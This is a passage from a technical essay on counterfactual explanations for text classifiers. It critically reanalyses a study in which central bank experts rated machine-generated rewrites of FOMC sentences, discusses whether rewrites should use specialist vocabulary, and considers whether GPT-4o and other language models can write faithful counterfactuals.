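| Predicting the classifier's labels for new sentences, with and without the counterfactuals | Whether the explanations help people anticipate the classifier | Which part of an explanation helped |
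| Experts' own labels for the counterfactuals, given without seeing the target class | Whether the true class has changed | Whether the text is sensible |
| Experts' ratings of fit with the field, with reasons | Expert plausibility, and what is wrong when it is low | Anything about how the classifier works |

The third measurement would show whether the GPT-4o rewrite needed to change "the latter" to "the statement" to get the new label. If the classifier still predicts "neutral" with "the latter" restored, the edit wasn't needed. Edits can also change the label only in combination, so it is worth undoing them in pairs too.

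The prediction test comes closest to measuring faithfulness without access to the classifier's internals, but it needs careful scoring. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports one condition in which GPT-3.5 stood in for the user and saw written explanations of another answer. Its accuracy across all questions rose from 48% to 71%, but only because it answered more of them, 94% instead of 62%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered went from 77% to 76%. Requiring real users to answer every question would avoid this ambiguity.

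Perplexity can still help find broken sentences before they reach the experts, provided that somebody checks the rejected texts for correct but unusual terms. Asking experts separately about class and fit takes a little longer than asking for a single plausibility rating. But a low rating for the sentence about strong demand and low inflation would then come with a label, dovish, and a reason, both of which the people who maintain the classifier could use.

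## What did central bank experts make of generated counterfactuals?

A central bank could use counterfactuals while drafting a statement. If a classifier labels a sentence hawkish but the drafters meant it to be neutral, a rewrite that the classifier labels neutral might suggest clearer wording. Dobiczek (2025), in *Applying Counterfactual Explanations in Evolving Scenarios and Expert Domains*, gives this as a motive for testing text generators on central bank language. Dobiczek and colleagues presented the test, which included ratings by central bank staff, at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025. The 2024 master's thesis it was based on gives more detail.

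### Sentences, generators and raters

The FOMC dataset has 1,984 sentences for training and 494 for testing. The classifier is a RoBERTa-large model that the dataset's creators fine-tuned on the training sentences. Its accuracy on the test set is about 71%, which Dobiczek and colleagues consider rather low.

Each test sentence received a random target class. Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC each had up to five attempts at reaching it, and the researchers kept the best one, or a random one if none succeeded. They chose this procedure to imitate a user who generates several rewrites and picks the best, and they acknowledge that it raises the flip rates. Suppose every Polyjuice attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success. Polyjuice's flip rate of 34% would then require only

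$$1-(1-p)^5=0.34\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.08$$

Attempts at the same sentence probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance of success per attempt is likely above 8%, though still below 34%.

Classifier errors may also have raised the flip rates. An online version of the test set, *fomc communication counterfactual*, pairs each target label with the label a person gave the original sentence, which the classifier doesn't always match. If the classifier mislabels 29% of the originals and its errors split evenly between the two wrong classes, it already gives about one original in seven the target label. Unless the researchers removed these sentences, a generator could "flip" them by changing almost nothing.

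Two groups rated the rewrites. The researchers recruited the lay raters online, all of them native English speakers from the United Kingdom and the United States. These raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 for three rewrites of each of 100 originals. Each rewrite received five ratings, for a total of 1,500. The lay raters didn't know the original or target classes.

The experts were nine employees of three central banks. Each received three originals with three rewrites of each, was told the original and target classes, and scored every rewrite for fluency and plausibility. They could also comment on what was missing. The median expert took about 18 minutes. Because the researchers again wanted five ratings per rewrite, only five originals, with 15 rewrites in total, got a full set of expert ratings.

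In a later talk, Dobiczek says that there were eight experts and that their employers included the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. Nine fits the survey design better, because five full sets of ratings require 25 pages and eight people completing three pages each would produce only 24.

### Fluent text that experts found implausible

These are the main results from Dobiczek and colleagues. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across rewrites.

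| Generator | Flip rate | Expert fluency | Expert plausibility | Lay fluency (expert-rated five) | Lay fluency (100 originals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 3.45 (0.9) | 2.45 (0.7) | 3.44 (0.7) | 3.40 (0.9) |
| PPLM | 0.51 | 2.26 (0.5) | 1.83 (0.3) | 2.48 (0.5) | 2.86 (0.7) |
| RELITC | 0.74 | 3.90 (0.6) | 2.12 (0.3) | 3.96 (0.5) | 3.43 (0.8) |

No generator's average plausibility score reached 3, which meant "sufficient" in the survey. RELITC flipped the most labels and produced the most fluent text, but the experts found Polyjuice's rewrites more plausible. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute this to RELITC's misuse of specialist terms.

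On the same five originals, the experts' fluency scores were within 0.22 of the lay raters' for every generator. Lay raters seem good enough to judge fluency, and they are much easier to recruit than central bankers. But their scores would have been misleading about RELITC, whose rewrites the experts thought read well but made little sense.

RELITC's lead in fluency depends heavily on which sentences people rated. It beat Polyjuice by only 0.03 over all 100 originals, but the lay raters put it ahead by 0.52 on the five that the experts also saw. RELITC may have done unusually well on those five, so it is safer to regard the two generators as about equally fluent.

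PPLM's rewrites were the most statistically plausible, with an average distance of 32.2 from real sentences of the target class, followed by RELITC at 33.3 and Polyjuice at 33.6. This order is the reverse of the experts' ranking, but the reversal is weak evidence of a real pattern. The distances vary by about 4 from one rewrite to the next, far more than the averages differ, and three methods have a one in six chance of landing in reverse order by luck.

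### What the experts wrote

The experts left 50 comments: 15 on Polyjuice, 18 on PPLM and 17 on RELITC. One of the originals they saw was the sentence about information reviewed at a meeting. Most of it is procedural and describes the Committee directing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to carry out transactions, but it ends with "the expansion in economic activity is still robust". The sentence is labelled neutral, and the target class was dovish. A central banker might have changed "still robust" to "slowing". RELITC kept "still robust" but changed what it describes, producing "the impact of the response is still robust".

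Dobiczek and colleagues print three experts' comments on this rewrite. One thought the change in meaning made the ending less clear. Another noticed the missing capital letters and found most of the text correct, but couldn't make sense of the new clause. The third wrote that "impact of the response" was so vague that it was hard to tell what the sentence would signal. The "response" could be the Federal Reserve's own policy or someone's reaction to that policy, and a robust impact might be a reason for more easing or for less.

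The experts disagreed more about the other two rewrites of this sentence. In Polyjuice's version, "the information was not suggests" a robust expansion. One expert found the whole message impossible to understand, while another thought that, grammar aside, it sounded a bit more dovish. PPLM's version dropped the economic assessment and ended with transactions in securities "not covered by the exchange act". One expert thought this sounded dovish because it implied transactions in additional securities. Another said it wasn't more dovish because it no longer had any link to the state of the economy. An average plausibility score hides this kind of disagreement. The experts also knew the target was dovish, which may have encouraged some of them to look for a dovish reading.

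Even the original's label is open to question. *fomc communication counterfactual* reports that the same dataset labels a sentence saying economic activity "has continued to expand at a solid pace" as hawkish, and a similar directive to the New York bank, which mentions only the goals of maximum employment and price stability, as dovish. An expert who read the robust expansion as hawkish would expect a larger change before calling the result dovish.

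More than half of the comments on Polyjuice were about irrelevant changes. One expert wrote that "the content and hence tone has not changed at all". Experts criticised PPLM mainly for unfinished sentences, but also for a conversational tone and misused terms. One found it "odd to call something subdued when it is at a three-year high". On RELITC, experts objected to terms that were factually wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. In three comments, experts said that a rewrite might point towards the wrong class, for example by making the sentence more hawkish when the target was dovish.

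The comments are better evidence of what kinds of errors occurred than of how common they were. The survey asked only what was missing, so an expert who liked a rewrite had little reason to comment. Some experts still said that rewrites by Polyjuice and RELITC might reflect the target class.

Polyjuice's plausibility scores varied the most, and examples from the thesis suggest why. Dobiczek and colleagues give a dovish sentence in which market-based measures of inflation compensation (the extra yield investors want for expected inflation) "remained low". To make it hawkish, Polyjuice changed "low" to "high", as a specialist probably would have. RELITC wrote that measures of "inflation unemployment" remained low, which isn't an economic term. But Polyjuice replaced another sentence, about long-term unemployment and low labour force participation, with one about an organisation that had 65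 members in its first year and 91 at the end of its second.

### Did smaller edits get better ratings?

Rewrites with larger edits tended to get lower fluency scores. The correlation between edit distance and fluency was −0.56 for the experts ($p=0.016$) and −0.21 for the lay raters ($p=0.0002$). The correlations were the same for tree edit distance. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer generators that make minimal changes.

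However, the correlation almost disappears within each generator. For the lay ratings, Dobiczek and colleagues report correlations of −0.03 for Polyjuice, −0.06 for PPLM and −0.11 for RELITC, none of them statistically significant. Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from differences between the generators. PPLM makes the largest edits and has the lowest fluency scores. But it also stops after 25 new tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and the survey told raters to take unfinished sentences into account. Letting PPLM finish its sentences might well raise its fluency scores without making its edits smaller.

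No automatic score reliably tracked expert plausibility:

| Automatic score | Correlation with expert fluency | Correlation with expert plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Perplexity ratio | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Edit distance | −0.56 | −0.12 |
| Tree edit distance | −0.56 | −0.28 |
| Embedding distance | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Distance from real target sentences | 0.13 | 0.28 |

None of the correlations with plausibility is significant, and two have the wrong sign for a useful measure. If those two were real, experts would prefer text that GPT-2 predicts less well and that is further from real examples of the target class.

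But the sample is too small to rule out a useful correlation. The published $p$-values are consistent with 18 rewrites, so the researchers probably included a sixth original with only a couple of ratings. At that sample size, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.47 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between edit distance and plausibility runs from about −0.56 to 0.37, so the true relationship could be as strong as the one with fluency, absent, or in the opposite direction.

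### How much five originals can show

The same problem affects the ranking of the generators. Polyjuice's lead over RELITC in plausibility is 0.33. Treating the two sets of five rewrites as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7^2}{5}+\frac{0.3^2}{5}}\approx 0.34$$

The lead is about as large as its standard error, so another five originals could easily reverse it. Comparing rewrites of the same original might be more precise, but it would still use only five original sentences.

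The low scores themselves are more convincing. Approximate 95% intervals for average plausibility are 1.5 to 2.2 for PPLM and 1.7 to 2.5 for RELITC, both well below 3. Polyjuice's interval is 1.6 to 3.3, so its true average might be "sufficient". These intervals assume the five originals are typical of FOMC sentences, but the lay fluency scores suggest they weren't entirely typical for RELITC.

It is also unclear what score a good counterfactual would have received, because the experts didn't rate any rewrites by people, which the dataset lacks, or score the originals. Some real sentences in the dataset would lose points under the survey's definition of fluency. One reads, in full, "The unemployment rate fell to 5.", apparently because a program split the text at a decimal point. If people can write a counterfactual in four or five minutes, a central banker could have written one for each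 of the five originals in about half an hour. Including these among the generated rewrites would have shown whether 2.45 is far from what a specialist can achieve.

An earlier study with finance experts had a more favourable result, but it used an easier test. The experts rated Yang and colleagues' rewrites of merger news as more plausible and more reasonable than HotFlip's. HotFlip doesn't check whether a new word makes sense, so a method can beat it and still produce rewrites that a specialist wouldn't accept.

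In the thesis, Dobiczek and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the low plausibility. The generators may be too simple for the task, and the classifier may be so noisy that even an adversarial-looking text can flip its label. The second explanation fits RELITC better than Polyjuice, because RELITC uses the classifier to decide where to edit, while Polyjuice writes without it. Running the same generators on a more accurate classifier would help distinguish between the two explanations.

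The study reveals little about faithfulness in either case. It reports faithfulness scores of 0.18 for Polyjuice, 0.34 for PPLM and 0.54 for RELITC, but Dobiczek and colleagues call this a simplified measure and note that it depends heavily on the flip rate. Unsurprisingly, it ranks the generators in the same order as the flip rate does.

The results cover one dataset from one central bank, and the generators use language models from 2018 and 2019. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, but the experts didn't rate its rewrites. Current models would probably avoid the broken grammar and unfinished sentences, but we can't tell from these ratings whether they would also avoid subtler errors in policy meaning.

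### Rewrites that never flipped the label

Many of the texts the experts rated may not have been counterfactuals, since the researchers kept a random attempt whenever every attempt failed to reach the target class. If the five originals were typical, the flip rates imply that about seven of the 15 rewrites didn't reach it, including three of Polyjuice's five. When an expert complained that a Polyjuice rewrite hadn't changed the tone, the classifier's label may not have changed either. In that case, the generator failed, but the classifier didn't accept a rewrite that the expert rejected.

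Dobiczek and colleagues reply that the problems the experts described appeared throughout the generated texts, whether or not the label had flipped. They also recalculated the automatic scores using only successful rewrites and found "no major differences".

The recalculation supports them on most scores. Average edit distance, for instance, rises only from 0.31 to 0.36 for Polyjuice and falls from 0.14 to 0.12 for RELITC. But the distance from real target sentences drops from 33.6 to 29.1 for Polyjuice and from 32.2 to 29.6 for PPLM, while RELITC's stays at about 33.3. Polyjuice thus goes from last place to first, and the reversal between statistical and expert plausibility disappears. More importantly, the recalculation covers only automatic scores, which the study's results show are a poor guide to expert plausibility. The experts' ratings would also have to be split by whether the label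 flipped.

Anyone can now reanalyse the survey, because in November 2025 the researchers released the raw results, the rewrites and their code as Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), *Software and data underlying the publication*. There are only about eight successful rewrites, so a reanalysis could correct individual examples but not settle the ranking. No independent replication with more sentences seems to have appeared. The code could also show how PPLM was set up. According to the thesis, PPLM received the first fifth of each original, up to ten words, yet its rewrite of the sentence about the robust expansion keeps the first 29 words.

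## Should counterfactuals use specialist vocabulary or avoid it?

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude from their expert survey that generators that don't use specialist words may be preferable in specialist fields, which they call surprising. They take this to suggest that faithfulness can matter as much as plausibility. But they also warn that generators that don't account for the classifier or the field's vocabulary might fail on specialist text. Both statements could be true of a generator that handles specialist terms well enough to leave them out when its confidence in them is low, but the study didn't include one.

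### From misused terms to no terms

The argument seems to run as follows:

1. PPLM and RELITC use specialist words and often misuse them.
2. Central bankers find texts with misused terms less plausible.
3. Polyjuice adds few specialist words, and its rewrites got the highest plausibility ratings.
4. So a generator that avoids specialist words may be preferable in a specialist field.
5. So faithfulness can matter as much as plausibility.

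The experts' comments support the idea that misused terms make counterfactuals less plausible, but ordinary words can reduce plausibility just as much. The survey's sample question starts from a neutral sentence about whether a lack of momentum in Congress means a lack of support for inflation targeting. The rewrite, meant to be dovish, replaces "inflation targeting" with "the president's executive orders" and breaks off partway through a second sentence. It misuses no monetary terms, but it is no longer about monetary policy.

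Polyjuice's higher ratings could have causes other than vocabulary, because nobody varied the vocabulary on its own. Polyjuice has no rule against specialist terms. It also flipped the fewest labels, and a rewrite that keeps the original policy stance has less opportunity to misuse a policy term. Even if misused terms explained all of RELITC's low ratings, that would show only that a generator should use terms correctly or leave them out.

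GPT-4o's rewrites, which the experts didn't rate, suggest that the right vocabulary depends on the sentence. To make a dovish sentence neutral, GPT-4o described inflation as running at "a stable rate" instead of "a fairly low rate", a change that needs no specialist terms. To make a neutral sentence dovish, it added a need for "more accommodating monetary policy", where "accommodating" is close to the standard term "accommodative".

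The argument is weakest in its step to faithfulness. The experts rated plausibility, and Polyjuice has the loosest connection to the classifier, so choosing it for its ratings would put plausibility ahead of faithfulness. Perhaps Dobiczek and colleagues mean that specialist words don't reliably make a text more plausible, so there is little reason to give up faithfulness for them. That argument is better, but it supports using generators that follow the classifier, and RELITC does this more than Polyjuice. In the conclusions of a talk in October 2025, Dobiczek left out the advice about vocabulary and called for involving the classifier in generation.

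Removing specialist terms can also take a sentence outside the range of the classifier's training data. *Op-Fed* reports that the FOMC dataset was built with a filter of field-specific keywords, so a rewrite that loses all of them may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The rewrite's label would then reveal little about how the classifier treats normal policy text.

### Taking the new words from the classifier

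Yang and colleagues' generator, REP-SCD, takes its substitutes from lists of the words that most influence the classifier, whether or not they are specialist terms. Five finance experts rated 20 examples each on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave REP-SCD an average of 4.35 for plausibility, compared with 2.00 for HotFlip, and 4.00 for reasonableness (whether the explanation makes sense), compared with 3.15.

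Yang and colleagues asked mainly about grammar and comprehension, so the 4.35 is more comparable to RELITC's 3.90 for fluency than to the central bankers' 2.12. The gap between 4.35 and 2.12 therefore doesn't show that word lists solve the problem. Reasonableness is closer to expert plausibility, but it concerns the whole explanation and doesn't require the text to resemble real text from the field. The scores also cover rewrites that delete or insert words, so they don't isolate the effect of the lists. Because the 100 examples were divided among five people, we can't check whether two experts would have agreed.

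As in the central bank survey, the experts didn't score the unchanged originals. In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), Gilo and Markovitch had raters score how much both the original and counterfactual texts read like film reviews. The counterfactuals averaged 3.33 out of 5, which would look mediocre alone but is close to the real reviews' average of 3.66.

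The word lists are more informative than the ratings. Of the 15 words that pushed the classifier most strongly towards "rumour", about 12 are everyday words, including "talks", "could", "may", "if" and "this". "Diligence", presumably from "due diligence" (the checks a buyer makes before a deal), and "takeover" are closer to specialist terms. The list for completed deals includes "consideration", which in this field often means the price paid, while the list for rumours includes "considering". Someone outside the field might read the two as forms of the same word.

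"Could" is on both lists, with a score of 2.484 for rumours and 1.360 for completed deals, so its effect must depend on the context. The scores are sums over the test set, so a word that moves the output by 0.05 in each of 50 articles scores 2.5, while one that moves it by 1.3 in a single article scores only 1.3. "Could" may therefore outrank "diligence" because it is more common, even if "diligence" has more effect where it occurs.

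Experts might not have guessed these words. Yang and colleagues asked 26 PhD students and academics in economics and finance to predict the outcomes of deals. The participants were right 64% of the time and the classifier 89%. The classifier evidently uses patterns that the experts missed or weighed differently.

A counterfactual can use plain wording and still be implausible. One original text reports that Vivendi is in early discussions to sell a tenth of Universal Music Group for about €3 billion, and the counterfactual changes "billion" to "million". The change adds no jargon and is grammatical, but nobody in finance would believe the price. It is still useful for understanding the classifier, since it suggests that the word for the size of the deal affects the prediction.

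### Using the words the model responds to

A counterfactual edit should add and remove words that affect the classifier's prediction, whether or not they are specialist terms. A word is a specialist term because of how people in the field use it, but an edit's faithfulness depends on what the classifier has learned. A rule that always favours specialist terms, or always avoids them, will therefore produce unfaithful edits for some classifiers.

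Avoiding jargon can hide the model's reason. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word. A positive total means hawkish, a negative total means dovish, and zero means neutral. "Restrictive" scores +3, "accommodative" scores −3, "low" scores −1, and all other words score zero.

| Sentence | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "The Committee agreed that policy should remain restrictive" | +3 | Hawkish |
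| Rewrite with a term: "The Committee agreed that policy should remain accommodative" | −3 | Dovish |
| Plain rewrite: "The Committee agreed that interest rates should remain low" | −1 | Dovish |
| New sentence: "The Committee agreed that interest rates should remain high" | 0 | Neutral |
| New sentence: "The Committee agreed that policy was no longer restrictive" | +3 | Hawkish |

Both rewrites flip the label, and a lay reader would probably prefer the plain one. But the plain rewrite suggests that the classifier follows the level of interest rates, so the reader would expect the sentence about high rates to be labelled hawkish. The rewrite with the specialist term changes only one word and draws attention to "restrictive". It doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the rest of the sentence, but it shows an auditor which word to test next. Testing the sentence with "no longer restrictive"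 would then expose the fault.

Adding jargon can also suggest a reason that the classifier did not use. Suppose a similar classifier for merger news labels positive totals as completed deals and negative totals as rumours. "Could" scores −2, "agreed" +3 and "diligence" −1. The original sentence, "The group could buy its smaller rival", scores −2, so it is labelled a rumour. Changing it to "The group agreed to buy its smaller rival" raises the score to +3. A generator designed to sound professional might instead write "After satisfactory due diligence, the group agreed to buy its smaller rival", which scores +2. This also flips the label, and a finance expert might find it more convincing because satisfactory checks make a deal more likely. But the added phrase lowers the score, as deleting it and rerunning the classifier would show.

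Real classifiers don't simply add up words, so finding out what they respond to takes many such tests, and the answer will be approximate. The principle also doesn't guarantee plausible text, because if the classifier responds to a misused term, a faithful edit may have to misuse it too.

### Can language models handle the terms?

A generator can only follow this principle if it can write the terms correctly. A word's rarity seems to matter more than whether it is technical. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested language models on the ancient Greek of Galen, a physician and philosopher. The models could translate common technical words such as *krasis* (mixture) but failed on obscure ones. In the two passages where translation failed catastrophically, over 40% of the terms were rare in a large, mainly literary collection of Greek, compared with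 at most 24% in any other passage. Since "restrictive" and "inflation" are common in English, current models may have much less trouble with central bank language than with the names of unusual compounds or diseases.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that models are less reliable on specialist terms because these often split into several tokens, and that models choose frequent tokens more readily. A generator may therefore drift towards ordinary wording for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

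Training on the field's own texts helped the models that Gambacorta and colleagues tested on central banking idioms, but it doesn't always help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version chose the right definition of a term from five options slightly less often (74.1% against 76.1%, a difference that could be chance). It was clearly worse at judging whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, with 53.1% correct against 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

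On 368 items the general model was right and the medical model wrong, and in 367 of them the medical model had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. A generator with the same bias might treat ordinary words as specialist terms and emphasise them when the classifier doesn't. But recognising jargon is a different task from writing it, and Keng and Sun compared only one pair of models, whose training data they didn't control. The result is a reason to test a field-trained generator before trusting it, but it doesn't show that such training usually does harm.

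### How readers respond

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) found across nine experiments with 6,698 people that jargon made explanations more satisfying to lay readers but harder to understand. People assumed that the jargon filled gaps in incomplete explanations. The effect on poor explanations shrank when people first tried to explain the matter themselves. A counterfactual is always an incomplete account of the classifier, so a decorative term such as "due diligence" could lead readers to trust the counterfactual more than they should.

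Experts may be harder to impress with specialist vocabulary. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, who added irrelevant neuroscience to good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts rated explanations higher when they included the neuroscience, especially the bad ones, while experts thought it made the good ones worse. A developer who tuned a counterfactual generator to satisfy lay readers might therefore add terms that specialists object to.

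Experts don't necessarily want the field's usual style either. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that 105 US attorneys understood and remembered contract excerpts better in plain English. MIT adds that lawyers preferred the plain versions and considered them just as enforceable. The contract-drafting blog Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* calls the work on lawyers' preferences misleading because of flaws in its design. The research is also hard to apply to counterfactuals because legalese combines rare words with convoluted grammar, and the lawyers may have preferred the plain versions for their simpler grammar. A central banker could find a short term such as "restrictive" easier than the phrase needed to replace it.

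Lay readers can misunderstand ordinary words. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* reports a survey of visitors to the Minnesota State Fair, in which 79% understood that a progressing tumour was bad news and only 67% knew that "positive nodes" meant the cancer had spread. A filter that blocked rare words would let both phrases through.

### Five ways to control the vocabulary

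These rewrites show how each approach might change the hawkish sentence "Risks to the inflation outlook were tilted to the upside" when the target class is neutral. The original sentence and the rewrites are invented.

| Approach | Possible rewrite | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| General infilling | "Risks to the inflation outlook were tilted to the left" | Everyday words in a technical construction |
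| Infilling trained on the field's texts | "Risks to the inflation outlook were tilted to the baseline" | Training data, and real terms in the wrong place |
| Approved word list | "Risks to the inflation outlook were tilted to the downside" | Experts' time, and no access to words off the list |
| Whole-phrase substitution | "Risks to the inflation outlook were broadly balanced" | A larger search and somewhat larger edits |
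| Phrase substitution with a gloss | The same, with a note that inflation seemed as likely to exceed the forecast as to fall short | Someone has to write and check the note |

General infilling needs no preparation. It is a reasonable choice when tests show that the classifier relies on ordinary words, but it will rarely find an unusual term that the classifier responds to.

An infilling model trained on a field's texts can produce its specialist terms, though small models can still get them wrong. Benoit Cea (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, trained a small language model on Spanish radiology reports. Its edits flipped more than 95% of labels in most settings, but their perplexity was about twice that of the originals. In one sample, "vasos coronarios" (coronary vessels) became "vasos costarios", which isn't a Spanish medical term.

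A developer can also add tokens to the model's vocabulary so that it stops splitting terms. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) does this for medical text by collecting 100 million tokens from the field and adding the 10,000 most frequent suitable ones. The method accepts only tokens made entirely of letters, so it would leave out many chemical names. *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval* (2026) gave a search model chemistry vocabularies of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. These improved results considerably, but more tokens aren't always better, because the larger vocabularies contained rare tokens that the model had too little data to learn well.

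Approved lists prevent some misuse, but someone has to decide which terms to include, and *Extracting domain-specific terms using contextual word embeddings* (2025) notes that "specialist term" has no clear definition. Its expert-made reference lists include words such as "force" and "unit" but omit others that look like terms. *Ornithologist* (2025), on central bank communications, adds that a word's presence alone can mislead because negations and modifiers change its meaning. In the table, "downside" is a correct term in a correct sentence, but it makes the sentence dovish instead of neutral.

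Dobiczek and colleagues left out methods that need word lists because a real user might not have them. That is a fair objection to lists that experts compile, but a program can extract lists like those of Yang and colleagues from any classifier it can query. Expert lists also serve a different purpose from extracted ones, which is to keep odd words out of the rewrite, including any that the classifier has learned to use.

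Whole phrases matter because changing several words together can have a much larger effect than the sum of changing each separately. Suppose the classifier gives the original text a 0.9 probability of being hawkish. Only changing "tilted" to "balanced" lowers it to 0.8, and only deleting "to the upside" lowers it to 0.7, but doing both lowers it to 0.1. The separate drops add up to 0.3, while the combined drop is 0.8, so a generator that scores each word separately would underestimate the phrase's effect.

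A language model could help find candidate phrases. In *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026), a study of Brazil's monetary policy committee, a model extracts short hawkish and dovish expressions from each passage and weights them from 0 to 1. It can extract both kinds from one passage, even though the passage gets a single label. The weights come from the language model, so researchers would still have to test each phrase on the classifier being explained.

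A gloss can explain a specialist term without changing the edit, but it probably won't make the text feel easy to read. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon disrupted reading even when the text defined it. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* gives "laparoscopy" as one of the terms and reports that readers felt just as disengaged when the terms were defined. But the researchers measured ease and interest, and a gloss might still help people understand what changed. The gloss should explain only the term, because a language model that also writes a reason for the decision may give one that the classifier didn't use.

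For most specialist classifiers, it is probably best to start by searching over whole phrases, using the classifier's output to identify which ones matter, and adding a short explanation for lay readers. Experts can mark misused terms without deleting them, so an auditor can still see what flipped the label.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test the claim that avoiding specialist words is better, researchers would need to change only the vocabulary. For each original, a specialist could write three versions: one with a correct term, one with a misused term and one in plain language. The versions should change the same part of the sentence by a similar amount, and the classifier should give all three the target label. Other experts should confirm beforehand that the correct-term and plain versions mean the same thing.

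About 36 originals might be enough. If the aim is to detect a difference $d$ of 0.33 points, the gap between Polyjuice and RELITC, and the standard deviation $s$ of the differences within an original is 0.7 (a guess), then an 80% chance of detecting it requires

$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.8\times 0.7}{0.33}\right)^2\approx 35$$

Fifteen experts could each rate one version of every original, so each version gets five ratings and nobody sees two versions of the same sentence. The experts should label each rewrite before learning the target class. If the plain versions score higher than those with correct terms, Dobiczek and colleagues' suggestion is right, at least about plausibility. If only the versions with misused terms score badly, the problem is misuse, which better generators could fix. The comments in the central bank survey make the second result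 more likely.

Faithfulness needs a separate test, using classifiers trained to rely on known words. Researchers could alter the training labels so that one classifier relies on a specialist term such as "accommodative" and another on an ordinary word such as "low", then check that the training worked. A larger group of participants would see either plain or specialist counterfactuals for one of the classifiers, then predict its labels for new sentences. If the principle is right, specialist edits should help more with the first classifier and plain edits with the second. If plain edits helped as much as specialist ones with both classifiers, there would be little reason to use specialist vocabulary.

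## Can large language models write faithful counterfactuals?

A large language model can write counterfactuals for another classifier's decisions or for its own. When it explains another classifier, the prompt is its only source of information about that classifier. When it explains itself, the same network makes the decision and writes the explanation, but so far this seems to give it only a small advantage. In both cases, the best evidence that a counterfactual is faithful comes from running the model being explained again on the edited text.

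### GPT-4o on central bank sentences

Dobiczek and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite FOMC sentences so that a classifier would assign them to a target class, making as few changes as possible and no more than five. They included in the prompt a few real FOMC sentences from the original sentence's class and a few from the target class. GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 25 sentences, and they compared its scores with those of the three older generators on the same 25.

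| Generator | Flip rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.29 | 74.0 | 0.36 |
| RELITC | 0.80 | 0.13 | 86.7 | 0.32 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.56 | 37.1 | 0.04 |
| Polyjuice | 0.36 | 0.26 | 86.5 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o flipped the labels of 22 sentences, only two more than RELITC. The researchers thought GPT-4o's sentences looked the best of the four, but it changed more than twice as much text as RELITC.

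GPT-4o also got the highest faithfulness score, although it had no information about how the classifier works. Dobiczek and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the score's dependence on the flip rate. Their results on the full test set are consistent with this explanation, since leaving out failed attempts raises Polyjuice's score from 0.18 to 0.49.

The lead over RELITC is also too small to mean anything. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about

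$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2+0.6^2}{25}}\approx 0.16$$

which is four times the lead of 0.04. RELITC's own score was 0.22 higher on the full test set. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is more faithful than RELITC. It does show that a generator can top this faithfulness score without knowing anything about the classifier.

### Why good text can say little about the classifier

GPT-4o's rewrites depend on the original text, the two class names and the example sentences. If a bank switched to another classifier that gave the original text the same label, GPT-4o would produce much the same rewrite. The rewrite alone therefore can't show how either classifier works.

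Suppose classifier A labels a sentence neutral if it contains "balanced" and hawkish otherwise, while classifier B labels it hawkish if it contains "rising inflation" and neutral otherwise. GPT-4o's rewrite of the FOMC sentence about risks drops "weighted toward rising inflation" and adds "balanced", which changes both labels from hawkish to neutral. A reader would draw the same conclusion about both classifiers, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

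The high flip rate shows that GPT-4o and the classifier mostly agree about what a hawkish, dovish or neutral sentence looks like. The failures are more informative than the flips. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so if an analyst expects 88% of rewrites to succeed, a flip carries 0.18 bits and a failure carries 3.1. The three sentences that GPT-4o couldn't flip are a good place to look for faults in the classifier, though GPT-4o may have rewritten them badly.

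Dobiczek and colleagues think a generator like this could be useful for producing new training data, but they expect it to introduce its own biases if it is used as an explainer.

### Testing each edit on the model

An uninformed writer is much more useful if an analyst tests its edits on the classifier. For example, the sentence "the risks of rising inflation were balanced" distinguishes the two imaginary classifiers, since A labels it neutral and B labels it hawkish. Who thought of the sentence, and why, doesn't matter because the label comes from the classifier.

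In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use this idea to explain language models' behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts. A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour, guesses at the cause and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

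In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The names evidently misled it. These counts would be just as valid even if the investigating model had proposed the edit for a bad reason.

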